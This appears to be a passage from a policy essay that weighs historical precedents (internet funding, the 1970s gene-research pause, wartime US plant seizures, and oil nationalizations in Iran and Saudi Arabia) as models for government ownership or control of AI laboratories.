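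Vermeer thinks the internet may be the best example of public money and private leadership working together. He also says this arrangement left the government less able to protect its own interests, though he does not claim to know whether more control would have been better. The comparison with AI is limited because the internet's founders saw no obvious danger to human life, whereas people have worried about the safety of AI from the beginning.

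Genetic engineering followed a third path, in which researchers restrained themselves. In the 1970s they paused certain experiments until they had agreed on safety rules, and laboratories around the world observed the pause. Self-restraint worked among a fairly small group of scientists who agreed about the risk. It failed in 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced that he had edited the genes of human babies, against his country's regulations. AI companies in 2026 had far more money at stake than the biologists of the 1970s and agreed much less about the danger.

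Well-known cases also draw attention away from short and ordinary ones. Hanna lists 64 seizures or groups of seizures between 1941 and 1945, one of which covered about 3,300 coal mines. Most were responses to a strike or a company's refusal to obey a labor ruling, and the government usually gave the property back. By the summer of 1945 it was taking over about one plant a week. Hanna is generally sympathetic to public ownership and counts temporary control as nationalization, which makes the practice look more radical than it was. But his list shows that the government could take over a business for a narrow purpose without meaning to keep it. The government also came close to seizing property in about twenty other disputes, which a history of takeovers would leave out.

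Researchers also tend to choose cases that people are already discussing. Vermeer picked his four technologies mainly because influential people had proposed them as models for AI. All 43 works in Hatz's review draw on nuclear history, so they cannot show whether another comparison would have been more useful. Hatz argues that people can learn something even from a poor match, for example when a policy that worked for uranium would clearly fail for software.

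Many countries nationalized their oil industries completely, and the results show what ownership alone can achieve. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares the foreign oil companies of the twentieth-century Middle East with the companies that now sell "sovereign AI" to governments. The oil companies trained local workers mainly to operate equipment and did most of their engineering and research elsewhere, so many countries still depended on foreign experts after nationalization.

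How a country took over also affected production. When Iran nationalized its oil in 1951, the British technicians left, Britain organized a boycott, and production collapsed. Saudi Arabia bought the American-owned company Aramco in stages between 1973 and 1980 and kept its former owners involved, so production continued. Both cases fit jhallard's warning about staff, and suggest that a gradual purchase on agreed terms is much less likely to drive staff away than a sudden seizure.

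Oil differs from AI, as Yew and colleagues acknowledge, because foreign oil companies had to bargain with the countries where the oil was, while AI companies can build a data center almost anywhere with enough power. Iran still had its oil after the British left, but a government that seized an AI laboratory and lost its researchers would be left with a model that was going out of date.

Many countries without a frontier laboratory are closer to the early oil states. They can provide the land, electricity and data for a national AI system and own the building it runs in, but still rely on an American company for chips, software and training. Yew and colleagues suggest checking whether local engineers can change the system and whether their skills would be useful with another supplier's products. If not, the government owns the equipment but has to ask the supplier to make changes.
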